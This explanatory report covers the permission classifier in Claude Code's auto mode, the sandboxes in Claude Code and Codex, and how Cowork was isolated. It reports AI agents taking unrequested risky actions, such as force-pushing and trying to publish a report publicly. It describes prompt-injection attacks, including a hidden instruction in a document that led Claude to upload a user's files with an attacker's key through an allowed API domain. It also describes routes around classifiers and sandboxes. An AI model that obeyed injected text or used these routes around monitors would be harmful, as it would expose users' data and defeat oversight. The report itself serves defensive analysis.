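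In the March design, the classifier worked in two stages. A fast filter gave a yes-or-no answer and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the model considered the same material again, reasoning step by step. It would block the deletion because it would be hard to reverse and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Claude receives the refusal and can look for a safer way or ask the developer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person.

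The classifier receives the user's messages, Claude's tool calls and the project's standing instructions to Claude. Claude Code removes Claude's own explanations so that Claude can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, where hostile text from a web page or file would appear. If a file tells Claude to send the project's passwords to an outside address and Claude tries to, the classifier can block the transfer without reading the file, because nothing the user said called for it. But without tool results, the classifier can't tell whether Claude looked up a job number or made it up when Claude proposes to cancel a job the user never named.

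Claude itself still reads those tool results, but a separate probe scans them first and adds a warning if the text looks like an injection. An attacker therefore has to get past the probe and mislead Claude into proposing an action that seems to match the user's request.

A user's instructions can change what the classifier allows. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks uploads that it would normally allow. But it rereads the conversation to find that instruction, so the block can be lost if Claude Code drops the message when it condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must always apply. Permission has to be specific. For example, telling Claude that it may force-push (overwrite a branch's shared history) has no effect unless the user also names the branch.

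Auto mode also sets aside very broad allow rules, such as one for Python with any arguments, because commands that matched them would otherwise skip the classifier. Narrow rules still apply, so if a developer has allowed exactly `npm test`, the test files run without review whether or not auto mode is on.

### What the classifier misses

In March, Anthropic published error rates in both directions, for the fast filter alone and for the two stages together:

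| Test | Cases | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in employees' real use | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real unrequested risky actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but increased the number of dangerous actions that got through. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because blocking one harmless action in twelve would bring back the interruptions that auto mode was meant to end.

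The 17% represents about nine misses among actions that Claude attempted in employees' sessions without being asked, and that someone refused at the time or flagged afterwards. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated that as permission to force-push.

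The March test used real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, while August's study used obviously dangerous commands that the researchers supplied, so the fall from 17% in March to 11% in August is not evidence of progress.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, provided a better measure of improvement by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks Apollo shared, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Apollo had withheld. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

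Vague requests seem to be much harder for auto mode. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for server and deployment work that made the goal clear but not the target, scale or risk. Claude took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised. More than a third of the 253 were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. Among the other 160, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

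Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases and don't think their result contradicts the 17%. But the skipped edits are a weakness in the design that a better classifier wouldn't fix. When the usual command for a task wasn't available, agents often edited a file to get the same effect.

Like an allowlist, the classifier can miss harm that comes from a project's files and doesn't show in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clean-up command that deletes only old build files in one project but also deletes the source code in another.

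An alternative, Caper, runs the command first, in a container without network access. A model then reviews a short report of what the command did, such as which files it changed and whether it read any passwords. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. Of 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool concealed harmful behavior, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

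One of those six systems was auto mode, but Wu and colleagues ran it with a different company's model as the classifier, so its score doesn't apply to the product people use. Caper also can't undo anything outside the container, so it suits a build or a test run better than a change to a live website. Claude Code does something similar on a small scale by checking for unsaved work before a command that would discard it and passing the result to the classifier.

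### The new default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview on the Team plan. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, but at first left it optional for large organisations and for people who use Claude through the API or another company's cloud. Since version 2.1.283, it has been the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Users can still choose Manual mode, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

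Anthropic supported the change with data from real May and June sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the controlled study because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because flagged sessions aren't typical.

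Anthropic's staff use auto mode by default too. In one incident, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. A tired person could easily have approved the attempt, since the task was to share the report.

### Willison's objection and the case for containment

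*Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), published the day auto mode launched, says its author was unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature". Willison also noticed that the default rules let Claude install any package a project already listed. Those rules wouldn't protect users if an attacker had tampered with a listed package, as had happened to the AI library LiteLLM that same morning. He wanted coding agents to run in a sandbox by default.

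By August, Willison fully accepted that auto mode was better than constant prompts, but he noted that it had still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Later that month, after the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a way past auto mode, Willison (2026) again concluded in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that agents at risk of attack need a sandbox.

Limiting retries doesn't remove the problem, because even with a small miss rate, the chance that at least one attack succeeds rises quickly with repeated attempts. If each attack had an independent 7% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of three would succeed about 20% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, so this figure isn't an estimate of the danger to a typical user.

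Anthropic doesn't dispute this. It argues that any probabilistic defence will miss something, so limits on the agent's environment should cap the damage. Its sandbox had already cut approval prompts by 84%, and a tight boundary makes it safer to leave an agent unattended. But if an agent has legitimate access to a shared server, the sandbox won't stop it from deleting a colleague's branch there, while the classifier might.

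Auto mode and the sandbox work better together, and the disagreement with Willison is mostly about which should come first. His order seems right for anyone whose agent reads material from strangers. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. The sandbox is a separate setting, so people who rely on auto mode should check that the sandbox is on. Anthropic still recommends that a person review Claude's actions when it makes important changes to live systems.

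### Settings that took effect before the trust question

Claude Code is supposed to ask whether the user trusts a project's folder before it acts on the project's settings. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had answered.

In the most direct case, a developer downloaded a project to review someone's proposed change, and the project's settings included a hook script. Claude Code read those settings while starting up, before it asked whether to trust the folder, so the hook ran before the developer could refuse. The fix in each case was to process a folder's settings only after the user had accepted the folder.

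OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) records a similar mistake in versions before 2.1.53. Claude Code read its permission mode from the project's settings before checking whether to show the trust question, so a malicious project could suppress the question. Claude Code now ignores project settings that would turn on auto mode or the mode that bypasses prompts.

A later flaw had a different cause. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 used a file inside the project to help determine whether the user had already trusted the folder, but didn't validate its contents. A malicious project could therefore include a file that made Claude Code treat the folder as trusted. Version 2.1.84 fixed this.

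Anthropic advises developers of similar tools to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from the same machine with the same caution as requests from the internet. OpenClaw's developers had mistakenly trusted local connections, exempting them from password limits.

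## Claude Code and Codex: sandboxes around shell commands

A rule or a classifier checks a command before it runs, and either can be wrong about what the command will do. With a sandbox, the operating system blocks any attempt by the running command to change a file or reach a network address outside set limits. Claude Code and Codex both have such a sandbox, but only Codex turns it on by default.

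### A test run inside the sandbox

Suppose a developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox and asks Claude to fix the date calculation in a JavaScript project. Claude edits the code and proposes `npm test`. With the settings that Anthropic describes as the defaults, the test run would go like this:

1. Claude Code checks the command against the developer's deny and ask rules. None matches, so it starts the command in the sandbox without asking.
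2. The operating system applies the limits to npm and to every program npm starts, including the test runner and the packages it loads.
3. The tests save a cache file in the project folder. The operating system allows this, because commands may write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added.
4. A package tries to change a file elsewhere in the developer's home folder. The operating system refuses, and the package gets an error.
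5. One test contacts an outside server. The command has no direct route to the network, so the request goes to a proxy, a relay program that Claude Code runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox. The proxy looks for the server's name on a list of allowed domains.
6. The list starts empty, so in Manual mode Claude Code asks the developer about the server while the command waits.

In auto mode, Claude instead lists the hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. Its approval covers only that command and adds nothing to the permanent list.

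Programs can reach allowed hosts only through the proxy. Tools such as npm use it automatically, but most database drivers try to connect directly and fail, even if the developer has allowed the host. This is annoying, but it's better than letting a program avoid the domain check by ignoring the proxy.

By default, the proxy also refuses to connect to an approved domain name that resolves only to the developer's own machine. This prevents an outside domain from being used to reach private local services. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address an approved name resolved to.

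### The components on macOS and Linux

On a Mac, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, a sandboxing framework built into the operating system. Seatbelt enforces the limits on files and by default blocks every network connection except the one to the proxy.

On Linux, Bubblewrap, a tool that isolates programs without administrator rights, enforces the limits on files. The command runs in its own network namespace, which is isolated from the real network, so a relay called socat carries its traffic to the proxy.

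Linux users can also install a filter that Claude Code uses to block Unix domain sockets, which are channels between programs on the same machine. The filter is based on seccomp, a Linux kernel feature that restricts what a program may ask the kernel to do. Some sockets give access to very powerful programs, and a command that can use Docker's socket, for instance, effectively has access to the whole computer. The filter is optional, so a Linux user could have a working sandbox that doesn't block these sockets.

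Claude Code has no sandbox for native Windows and runs commands there without one. Windows users can run it inside WSL2, a Linux environment within Windows. Codex uses Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux, and it also has a sandbox for native Windows.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which announced the sandbox, argues that neither kind of limit is enough alone.

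If a developer limited file access but not network access, a malicious package in the tests could read the developer's SSH key, a secret used to log in to other computers, and send it to an attacker. Claude Code's default file limits wouldn't prevent this, because they mainly restrict writing and let a sandboxed command read almost the entire computer, including saved credentials.

If the developer limited only network access, the package couldn't send the key directly. But it could change a file that a program outside the sandbox, with full network access, runs later, such as a script the shell loads whenever the developer opens a terminal. Developers can turn off file isolation and keep the network limits, but Anthropic warns that commands could then widen their own access the next time they run. A downloaded project can't change this setting.

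For the same reason, Claude Code stops commands from changing certain files in folders where they can otherwise write. These files include Claude Code's own settings, shell startup files, and the hook scripts that git runs automatically. An allow rule can't override this protection. Without it, a command could add a hook to Claude Code's settings, and Claude Code would later run that hook outside the sandbox.

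Because the sandbox allows file reads by default, the safety of the developer's credentials depends heavily on the list of allowed domains. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub can let data leak out. The proxy also relies on the server name that the program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a program might be able to disguise its real destination. A company that needs more certainty can substitute its own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

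The announcement said that sandboxing keeps even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". The current documentation's description of the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary" is more accurate, because an injection can still damage the project's files and use any site the developer has approved.

### The 84% fall in prompts

Anthropic measured the 84% fall in approval prompts in its internal use. A fall of that size would take a developer from 50 prompts a day to 8. Anthropic's staff probably understand the sandbox better than most users and may run different commands, so other developers could see a smaller reduction. The figure also doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox prevented.

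The reduction depends on Anthropic's auto-allow mode, in which sandboxed commands normally run without a prompt. A developer can instead choose regular permissions mode, which keeps the same limits and the usual prompts. The additional prompts may not add much protection, because the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

In auto-allow mode, the developer's deny rules and specific ask rules still apply, and Claude Code still runs its normal permission checks before deleting a folder it recognises as critical.

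### What Claude Code leaves outside

The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. A session also includes other tools and programs, which have different limits:

| Outside the sandbox | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Claude's tools for reading and editing files | Permission rules for file paths |
| Claude's tools for fetching and searching the web | Permission rules for domains and tools |
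| Connected servers running on the computer | Permission rules for calling their tools; the server itself has the user's full access |
| Hooks | The user's own access to the computer |
| Excluded commands | Permission rules and, depending on the mode, a prompt or the classifier |
| Retries outside the sandbox | Permission rules and, depending on the mode, a prompt or the classifier |

Connected servers are programs that give Claude more tools, usually through a standard called MCP (Model Context Protocol). A local server might search a database or control a browser. Claude Code can block a call to one of the server's tools, but the sandbox doesn't restrict the server once it's running.

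A sandbox setting that blocks commands from reading a password file doesn't stop Claude's own file-reading tool from opening it. A permission rule that denies reading the file is better, because Claude Code applies it to the tool and also adds it to the sandbox's limits. The rule also blocks scripts that open the file directly, but only when the sandbox is on.

If the developer allows Claude's web tool to fetch pages from a domain, Claude Code also adds that domain to the sandbox's list of allowed domains. A developer who meant only to let Claude read documentation may therefore have let any sandboxed command connect to the site, and the command may be able to upload data there.

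**Excluded commands.** Some programs, such as Docker, don't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so a developer who needs Docker can list certain Docker commands to run outside it. If Claude proposes a line with several commands, the whole line runs in the sandbox unless the list covers every command in it.

A command excluded from the sandbox runs with the developer's full access. This is particularly risky if the command runs a script or reads a configuration file that Claude can edit. If a program only needs access to one more folder or domain, Anthropic recommends allowing that access within the sandbox instead of excluding the program.

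When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude can request to rerun it outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, the developer sees a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. In auto mode, the classifier decides whether to allow the retry. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the retry normally runs without review.

In Claude Code, a rule that allows a command also allows Claude to retry it outside the sandbox. If a developer has told Claude Code to stop asking about `npm test *` and the tests fail in the sandbox, Claude can rerun them outside it without a prompt. The rule saves little time when the sandbox is on, because most sandboxed commands already run without asking, but it removes the prompt before a command runs outside the sandbox.

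Anthropic acknowledges this weakness. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the limits to each command, and a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can lead it to run a command without them. The developer can turn retries off or add an ask rule for them, which overrides any allow rule.

### Defaults and strict settings

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the developer enables it. Even then, if a required component is missing or the platform doesn't support the sandbox, Claude Code runs commands without it by default.

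This choice lets people keep working, but it's a poor default for a security control. A developer who turned on the sandbox wants its limits, and may reasonably leave the agent unattended because of them. Claude Code's sandbox panel shows which components are missing, and Anthropic suggests having Claude run a few test commands to confirm that the limits work. Claude has to run them because a command the developer types directly into Claude Code usually runs outside the sandbox.

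Several settings close the gaps:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `failIfUnavailable` on | Claude Code exits at startup if the sandbox can't start |
| `allowUnsandboxedCommands` off | Claude can't retry a command outside the sandbox |
| `strictAllowlist` on | The proxy refuses unlisted domains without asking |
| `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` on | Commands can't read most of the user's files outside the working folders |

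Anthropic calls turning off retries "strict sandbox mode", but the name could be misleading. Excluded commands still run outside the sandbox, and if Claude Code can't start a sandbox, it runs commands without one unless the developer also changes a separate setting.

A project's files can also contain sandbox settings. Before version 2.1.285, a project could turn retries back on after the developer had turned them off in their personal settings. The developer's choice now takes priority, but the project may still be able to loosen other parts of the sandbox, for example by excluding a command from it. If an administrator turns off retries for an organisation, Claude Code ignores the project settings that would loosen the sandbox.

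### A boundary around the whole agent

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says the sandbox for shell commands is not enough by itself for fully unattended work, so developers also need to restrict Claude's other tools before leaving it unattended.

Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate package, applies the same kind of operating-system limits to the whole Claude Code process, so they cover file tools, hooks and local connected servers as well as commands. A container can also do this. A virtual machine offers the strongest separation because it has its own operating-system kernel.

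The runtime handles missing settings more safely than the built-in sandbox does. If it finds no settings file, it starts with the network blocked and writes allowed to only a few locations. If the file contains an error, the runtime refuses to start.

On Linux, the runtime identifies which sensitive files to protect only at launch, so it doesn't protect those in a project that Claude downloads later in the session. Anthropic advises developers to review writable folders after an unattended run.

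A larger boundary, such as a container around the whole agent, doesn't protect anything the developer puts inside it. If the container has network access, Claude may be able to send out whatever it can read. Code that the model reads goes to the model's provider with or without a sandbox.

### How Codex differs

Codex turns on its sandbox automatically. In the default mode, Codex can read files, edit the project and run routine commands without asking, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Commands can't use the network. Codex asks the user for approval if it needs network access or has to edit a file outside the project.

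OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends this mode for folders under version control and a read-only mode for other folders. This is sensible because version control lets the user undo unwanted edits.

The defaults compare as follows:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | On |
| Where commands can write, once it's on | Working folder, temporary folder and added folders | Project folder and temporary folders |
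| Network | A proxy checks each domain, and the list starts empty | Off |
| Request to go beyond the limits | Depends on the permission mode | Goes to the user |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | Has its own sandbox |

Codex also makes the project's `.git` folder and the folders that hold Codex's own settings read-only. Git records each saved version of the project in `.git`, so Codex can't save a new version without going outside the default limits. Claude Code protects only some files in that folder, such as hooks and settings, which is more convenient but leaves more files that a misled agent could damage.

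Codex has stricter defaults than Claude Code, but it can become the less strict of the two when a developer turns on network access for commands. Codex then allows unrestricted outside connections unless the developer also turns on a separate proxy, which blocks every outside domain the developer hasn't allowed. A developer who turns on the network to install one package could easily miss the proxy setting.

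When OpenAI uses Codex internally, it allows network access to expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It also requires its staff to keep Codex in one of the sandboxed modes.

With OpenAI's auto-review feature, users can have a second agent review eligible approval requests for exceptions. OpenAI says this agent considers the user's intent, the security policy, the environment and the action's likely impact. If the review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

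Codex's auto-review examines only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox or making a change through a connected app. Commands that stay inside the sandbox run without review. Claude Code's auto mode can be used without a sandbox, so its classifier may be the computer's only protection against a bad command. Codex's design is closer to what Willison recommended, because enforced limits apply first and a model decides only on exceptions.

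Codex's command rules can also bypass the sandbox's limits. OpenAI describes them as a way to allow, prompt for or forbid commands outside the sandbox. Li found that a matching allow rule turned off Codex's read-only sandbox, which fits that description. Someone who adds a rule just to avoid a prompt may not expect it to turn off the sandbox too.

**When Codex can't enforce the limits.** On Linux, Codex warns the user at startup if bubblewrap is missing and tries a bundled substitute. Its newer permission profiles, which combine file and network rules, are stricter. OpenAI's *Permissions* says that on a Mac, Codex refuses to run a command if the sandbox can't enforce the profile. On Linux and Windows, it also refuses profiles that combine file rules in ways the sandbox doesn't support.

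Like Claude Code's sandbox, these profiles apply to local commands. Connected servers, browser tools and apps have separate controls. But a user can run other programs under Codex's sandbox, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) gives a connected server as an example.

### The phishing exercise

Anthropic's phishing exercise in February 2026 is a useful test of these settings. Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same pasted prompt, so the result isn't a general success rate for phishing, but it shows that this attack didn't rely on a rare mistake by the model. Anthropic compares Claude to a human contractor, who would have done the same thing if given the same script.

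Only file and network limits would have stopped the theft, but Claude Code's default sandbox settings might not have been enough. Commands could still have read the credentials. The proxy would have held the connection to the unfamiliar address, but in Manual mode Claude Code would then have asked for approval from the same employee who had just agreed to run the prompt. In auto mode, a classifier that also relies on the user's apparent wishes would have decided whether to allow the connection.

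A developer who wants protection from this kind of attack should deny access to the credentials file, use the strict list of domains and turn off retries outside the sandbox. Claude's web tool and any connected servers need their own restrictions, because the sandbox's domain list doesn't cover them.

Blocking credentials would also stop legitimate work that needs them. Claude Code can instead give sandboxed commands a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential only on requests to approved hosts. A thief who obtained the placeholder couldn't use it to log in. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make this replacement, and that feature is still experimental. On Macs, placeholders work for credentials stored in environment variables (named values that programs inherit), but Claude Code blocks credential files completely.

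Both companies' cloud services also keep some credentials away from the agent. Claude Code on the web keeps the real GitHub credential outside the sandbox, and a proxy adds it to a request only after checking details such as which branch Claude is changing. Codex's cloud service provides secrets while it sets up the environment, then removes them before the agent starts work.

After the exercise, Anthropic's team shared the prompt in an internal Slack discussion, where someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive string to the discussion to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

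### Files that other programs trust

In July 2026, the company Pillar Security reported that four coding agents had written files inside their sandboxes that trusted programs outside the sandboxes then acted on. The agents were Codex, Cursor, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity.

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes the vendors' responses. Cursor fixed one of the flaws in version 3.0.0. OpenAI fixed a flaw in Codex and paid the researchers a reward. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity because it considered the flaws hard to exploit, and it didn't issue fixes.

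Google reasons that a developer would first have to trust a malicious project. That makes an attack harder, but the flaw still seems worth fixing because people regularly use coding agents on projects that strangers have written or contributed to.

An agent can affect programs outside its sandbox by writing files that those programs later trust. The sandbox restricts the command that writes a file, but not an outside program that later uses it. Claude Code and Codex both reduce this risk by blocking changes to known sensitive files, but these denylists can miss a file that a newly installed program treats as instructions.

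OpenAI advises users to be careful with changes to scripts, build steps and shared folders, because other tools or people may execute them outside the sandbox. This risk applies even to the date fix. If Claude edits the test files and the developer then runs `npm test` in an ordinary terminal, the tests run with the developer's full access. The developer should review the changes first or keep running the tests in a sandbox.

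## Claude Cowork: an approved network address that let files out

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, in January 2026. Fortune (2026) described it as building on the capabilities of Claude Code. Like Claude Code, it runs shell commands, but most of its users aren't programmers. Anthropic therefore ran it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, that could access only the folders the user had connected. Two days after the launch, researchers showed that an injected instruction could still make Cowork send files from those folders to a stranger through a network address that Anthropic had approved.

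### Commands that users can't judge

Suppose an office manager asks Cowork to delete old temporary files. Claude might write a one-line command that finds and deletes certain files in a folder. A developer could check it for mistakes, but the office manager probably couldn't tell it from a command that deletes everything.

Anthropic concluded that the boundary should be "absolute and always-on" when the typical user lacks the expertise to approve exceptions. Developers had already stopped reading many of their approval prompts, and people who can't read shell commands would have even less reason to refuse one.

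Cowork still asks for approval, mostly for actions whose consequences a non-programmer can understand. For example, it needs explicit permission to permanently delete files. Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, which covers the edition for US government agencies, adds that Cowork asks before it acts through a connector, a link to an outside service such as email. By default, shell commands run in the virtual machine without a prompt. This division is sensible because an office manager can judge whether to send an email to a client.

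Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* advises users to watch for unexpected behaviour, such as Claude opening files or websites they never mentioned, rather than check every command. Few people will do this throughout a long task, especially one that runs overnight, so the virtual machine has to provide most of the protection.

### What the virtual machine can reach

Cowork uses the hypervisors that Apple and Microsoft supply with their operating systems. A hypervisor runs a virtual machine and separates it from the host computer. In the first version, the virtual machine had its own Linux kernel, file system and running programs. Cowork mounted the workspace folder the user had selected and Claude's own `.claude` folder, which made these two host folders available inside the machine.

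If a bookkeeper connects a folder of invoices, code in the virtual machine can open the invoices but not the tax returns stored elsewhere on the disk. Claude Code's sandbox, by contrast, lets commands read almost every file on the computer by default.

The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's encrypted store for passwords and keys. The virtual machine gets a separate token with reduced permissions for each session, and revoking it doesn't affect the user's own login.

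The invoices themselves remain exposed, because Cowork mounts the entire folder and Claude's changes go straight to the disk. To limit the damage, Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, or let Claude edit files but not delete them. A company can also restrict which folders its staff may connect. A shortcut in a permitted folder can point to a forbidden one, so the software that enforces the restriction has to work out where a shortcut leads before it checks the location.

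Anthropic also planned for code that gains full control inside the virtual machine. Such code might be able to disable four of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms, because they depend on the system inside. The other two operate outside that system's kernel and should survive. Anthropic says the hypervisor boundary and vsock, a channel between the virtual machine and its host, confine the damage to the workspace. In July 2026, researchers reported ways past Cowork's local isolation on Macs and Windows. Anthropic closed the Mac report as "informative" without a direct fix, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. It rejected the Windows report because the attacker would already need to run code on the host, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026).

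### Why Anthropic moved the main loop outside

In the first design, the whole agent loop ran inside the virtual machine. Unlike in Claude Code, no program outside the virtual machine could grant an exception.

The drawback was that Cowork stopped working entirely if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left code execution inside, so Claude could still respond and help the user diagnose the fault. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Claude's file and web tools now keep working during such a failure, and only shell commands and other code stop.

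Anthropic also moved local connected servers out of the virtual machine. They were harder to audit inside it, and updating it could break the software they relied on. Servers that had to interact with a database or other program on the host couldn't run inside it at all.

| Part of Cowork | First design | Later local design |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Virtual machine | Host |
| Claude's file tools | Virtual machine | Host, with permission checks by the app |
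| Local connected servers | Virtual machine | Host, with the same access as the user's other programs |
| Shell commands and code Claude writes | Virtual machine | Virtual machine |

Anthropic says moving the loop had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still restricts the code Claude runs. That's fair for code, but the file tools now depend on permission checks in an ordinary application, so a bug in those checks could expose files that the first design kept out of reach. The new design also allows exceptions again. In the government edition, Claude's file tools can prompt the user for access outside the connected folders.

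Moving the connected servers seems the more serious change. A malicious server could read everything its user can, no matter which folders the user had connected. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software a person chooses to install, and lets administrators turn them off. A company whose staff can't assess the servers should probably turn them off.

### How the files got out

The leak didn't require an escape from the virtual machine. Suppose the bookkeeper saves a document from a stranger in the invoice folder and asks Cowork for the quarter's total. The document contains hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a secret that identifies a customer's account when a program uses an online service.

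In the case Anthropic describes, Claude followed instructions of this kind. It read other files in the workspace and used the attacker's key to upload them to the attacker's Anthropic account through Anthropic's Files API. Cowork's network proxy checked the destination against its allowlist. Anthropic's API was on the list because Cowork can't work without it, so the proxy let the upload through.

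The Decoder reported that the security company PromptArmor documented the flaw two days after Cowork's launch. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) called it a "creative workaround" for an allowlist intended to prevent this kind of theft. By 16 January, Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine, according to *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026).

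PromptArmor also said that Johann Rehberger had reported the underlying weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. If so, Anthropic released Cowork with a known weakness, and made it more serious by letting Cowork read a whole folder of work, when code in the chat product had no access to the user's file system.

Apart from the model, every component did what Anthropic or the user had configured it to do:

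| Component | What it was for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Connected folder | Giving Claude the files the user chose | Claude read files in that folder |
| Virtual machine | Keeping code away from the rest of the computer | The rest of the computer stayed out of reach |
| Keychain | Keeping the user's credentials out of the machine | The credentials stayed in the keychain |
| Network proxy | Blocking addresses that weren't on the list | The address was on the list |
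| Files API | Storing files for anyone with a valid key | The attacker's key was valid |

Protecting the user's credentials didn't help because the attacker had supplied a different one. Claude failed by following instructions in a stranger's document, but Anthropic had designed the virtual machine on the assumption that Claude would sometimes misbehave. The mistake was in the network rule, which checked the address the data was sent to, while no control checked which account would receive it.

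### Tying requests to the session

Anthropic fixed the leak by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy lets through only requests that carry the token issued for that machine's session. If an injected instruction supplies another key, the proxy rejects the request even though the destination is allowed. It also blocks request headers that would let someone use Anthropic's servers to fetch data from elsewhere.

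The servers couldn't have made this check because they can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other program that uses the API, and many customers legitimately upload files with their own keys. Only the virtual machine can identify requests that come from a Cowork session and should therefore carry that session's token.

Anthropic observes that the hypervisor and other widely used isolation tools held up across its products, while the first proxy, which it wrote itself, failed. The fix is another custom proxy, so it deserves the same suspicion. The new proxy also runs inside the virtual machine, so code that gained full control there might be able to interfere with it.

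Cowork's newer cloud sessions avoid that weakness. Since 6 October 2026, new tasks on individual plans run on Anthropic's servers, with each session in its own temporary sandbox. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, and code inside the sandbox can't reconfigure that proxy. The sandbox holds only session tokens that expire within hours, and connector tokens never enter it.

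The main reason Anthropic gave for the move was user complaints about the local virtual machine, rather than security. In *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026), Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic, explains that people disliked the virtual machine's effect on disk space, battery life and speed, and that work stopped when they closed their laptops. In a cloud session, Anthropic's servers process any local files that Claude opens through the desktop app. The model already ran in the cloud, but now the code that works on the files runs there too.

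### What an approved domain allows

Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows every function a program can reach there. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. When it allowed its own API so that Cowork could contact the model, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

The same reasoning applies to any service that accepts uploads from anyone with an account, because a rule that checks only the service's address can't distinguish the owner's account from a stranger's. Pluto Security reports that Cowork's default list on company plans included GitHub and two package registries, PyPI and npm. Evoke Security's *Part 2*, a guide for company security chiefs, gives a similar list for a setting called "Package managers only". Despite the setting's name, developers use registries and code hosts to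 publish software as well as download it.

An owner can often replace the broad permission with a narrower one:

| Type of service | Why an owner allows it | What the address may also permit | Narrower permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package registry | To download software | Publishing packages | A read-only copy run by the company |
| Code host | To fetch a project | Uploads to other accounts | Only the company's projects |
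| File storage | To open company documents | Saving files in another customer's storage | Only the company's account |
| Error reporting | To send crash reports | Reports to another customer's account | Only the company's key |

A proxy that enforces these permissions has to decrypt each request and apply checks specific to the service. Someone has to write those checks and update them when the service changes, which is a lot of work for a small company. Blocking services the agent doesn't need is easier. For cloud sessions, Anthropic turns network access off by default for organisations on its Enterprise plan, though an agent without network access can't install missing software.

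An ordinary domain allowlist is still useful because it stops a misled agent from sending files directly to an attacker's own server and leaves the owner with fewer services to examine. It works best when the owner checks what a stranger with an account on each listed service could receive.

The list doesn't cover all of Cowork's traffic, either. Anthropic says that on ordinary company plans, the network rules don't apply to web searches, page fetches or connectors. Cowork instead limits page fetches to search results and addresses the user has shared. The government edition checks every page fetch against the list, including redirects, but it also exempts searches and connectors.

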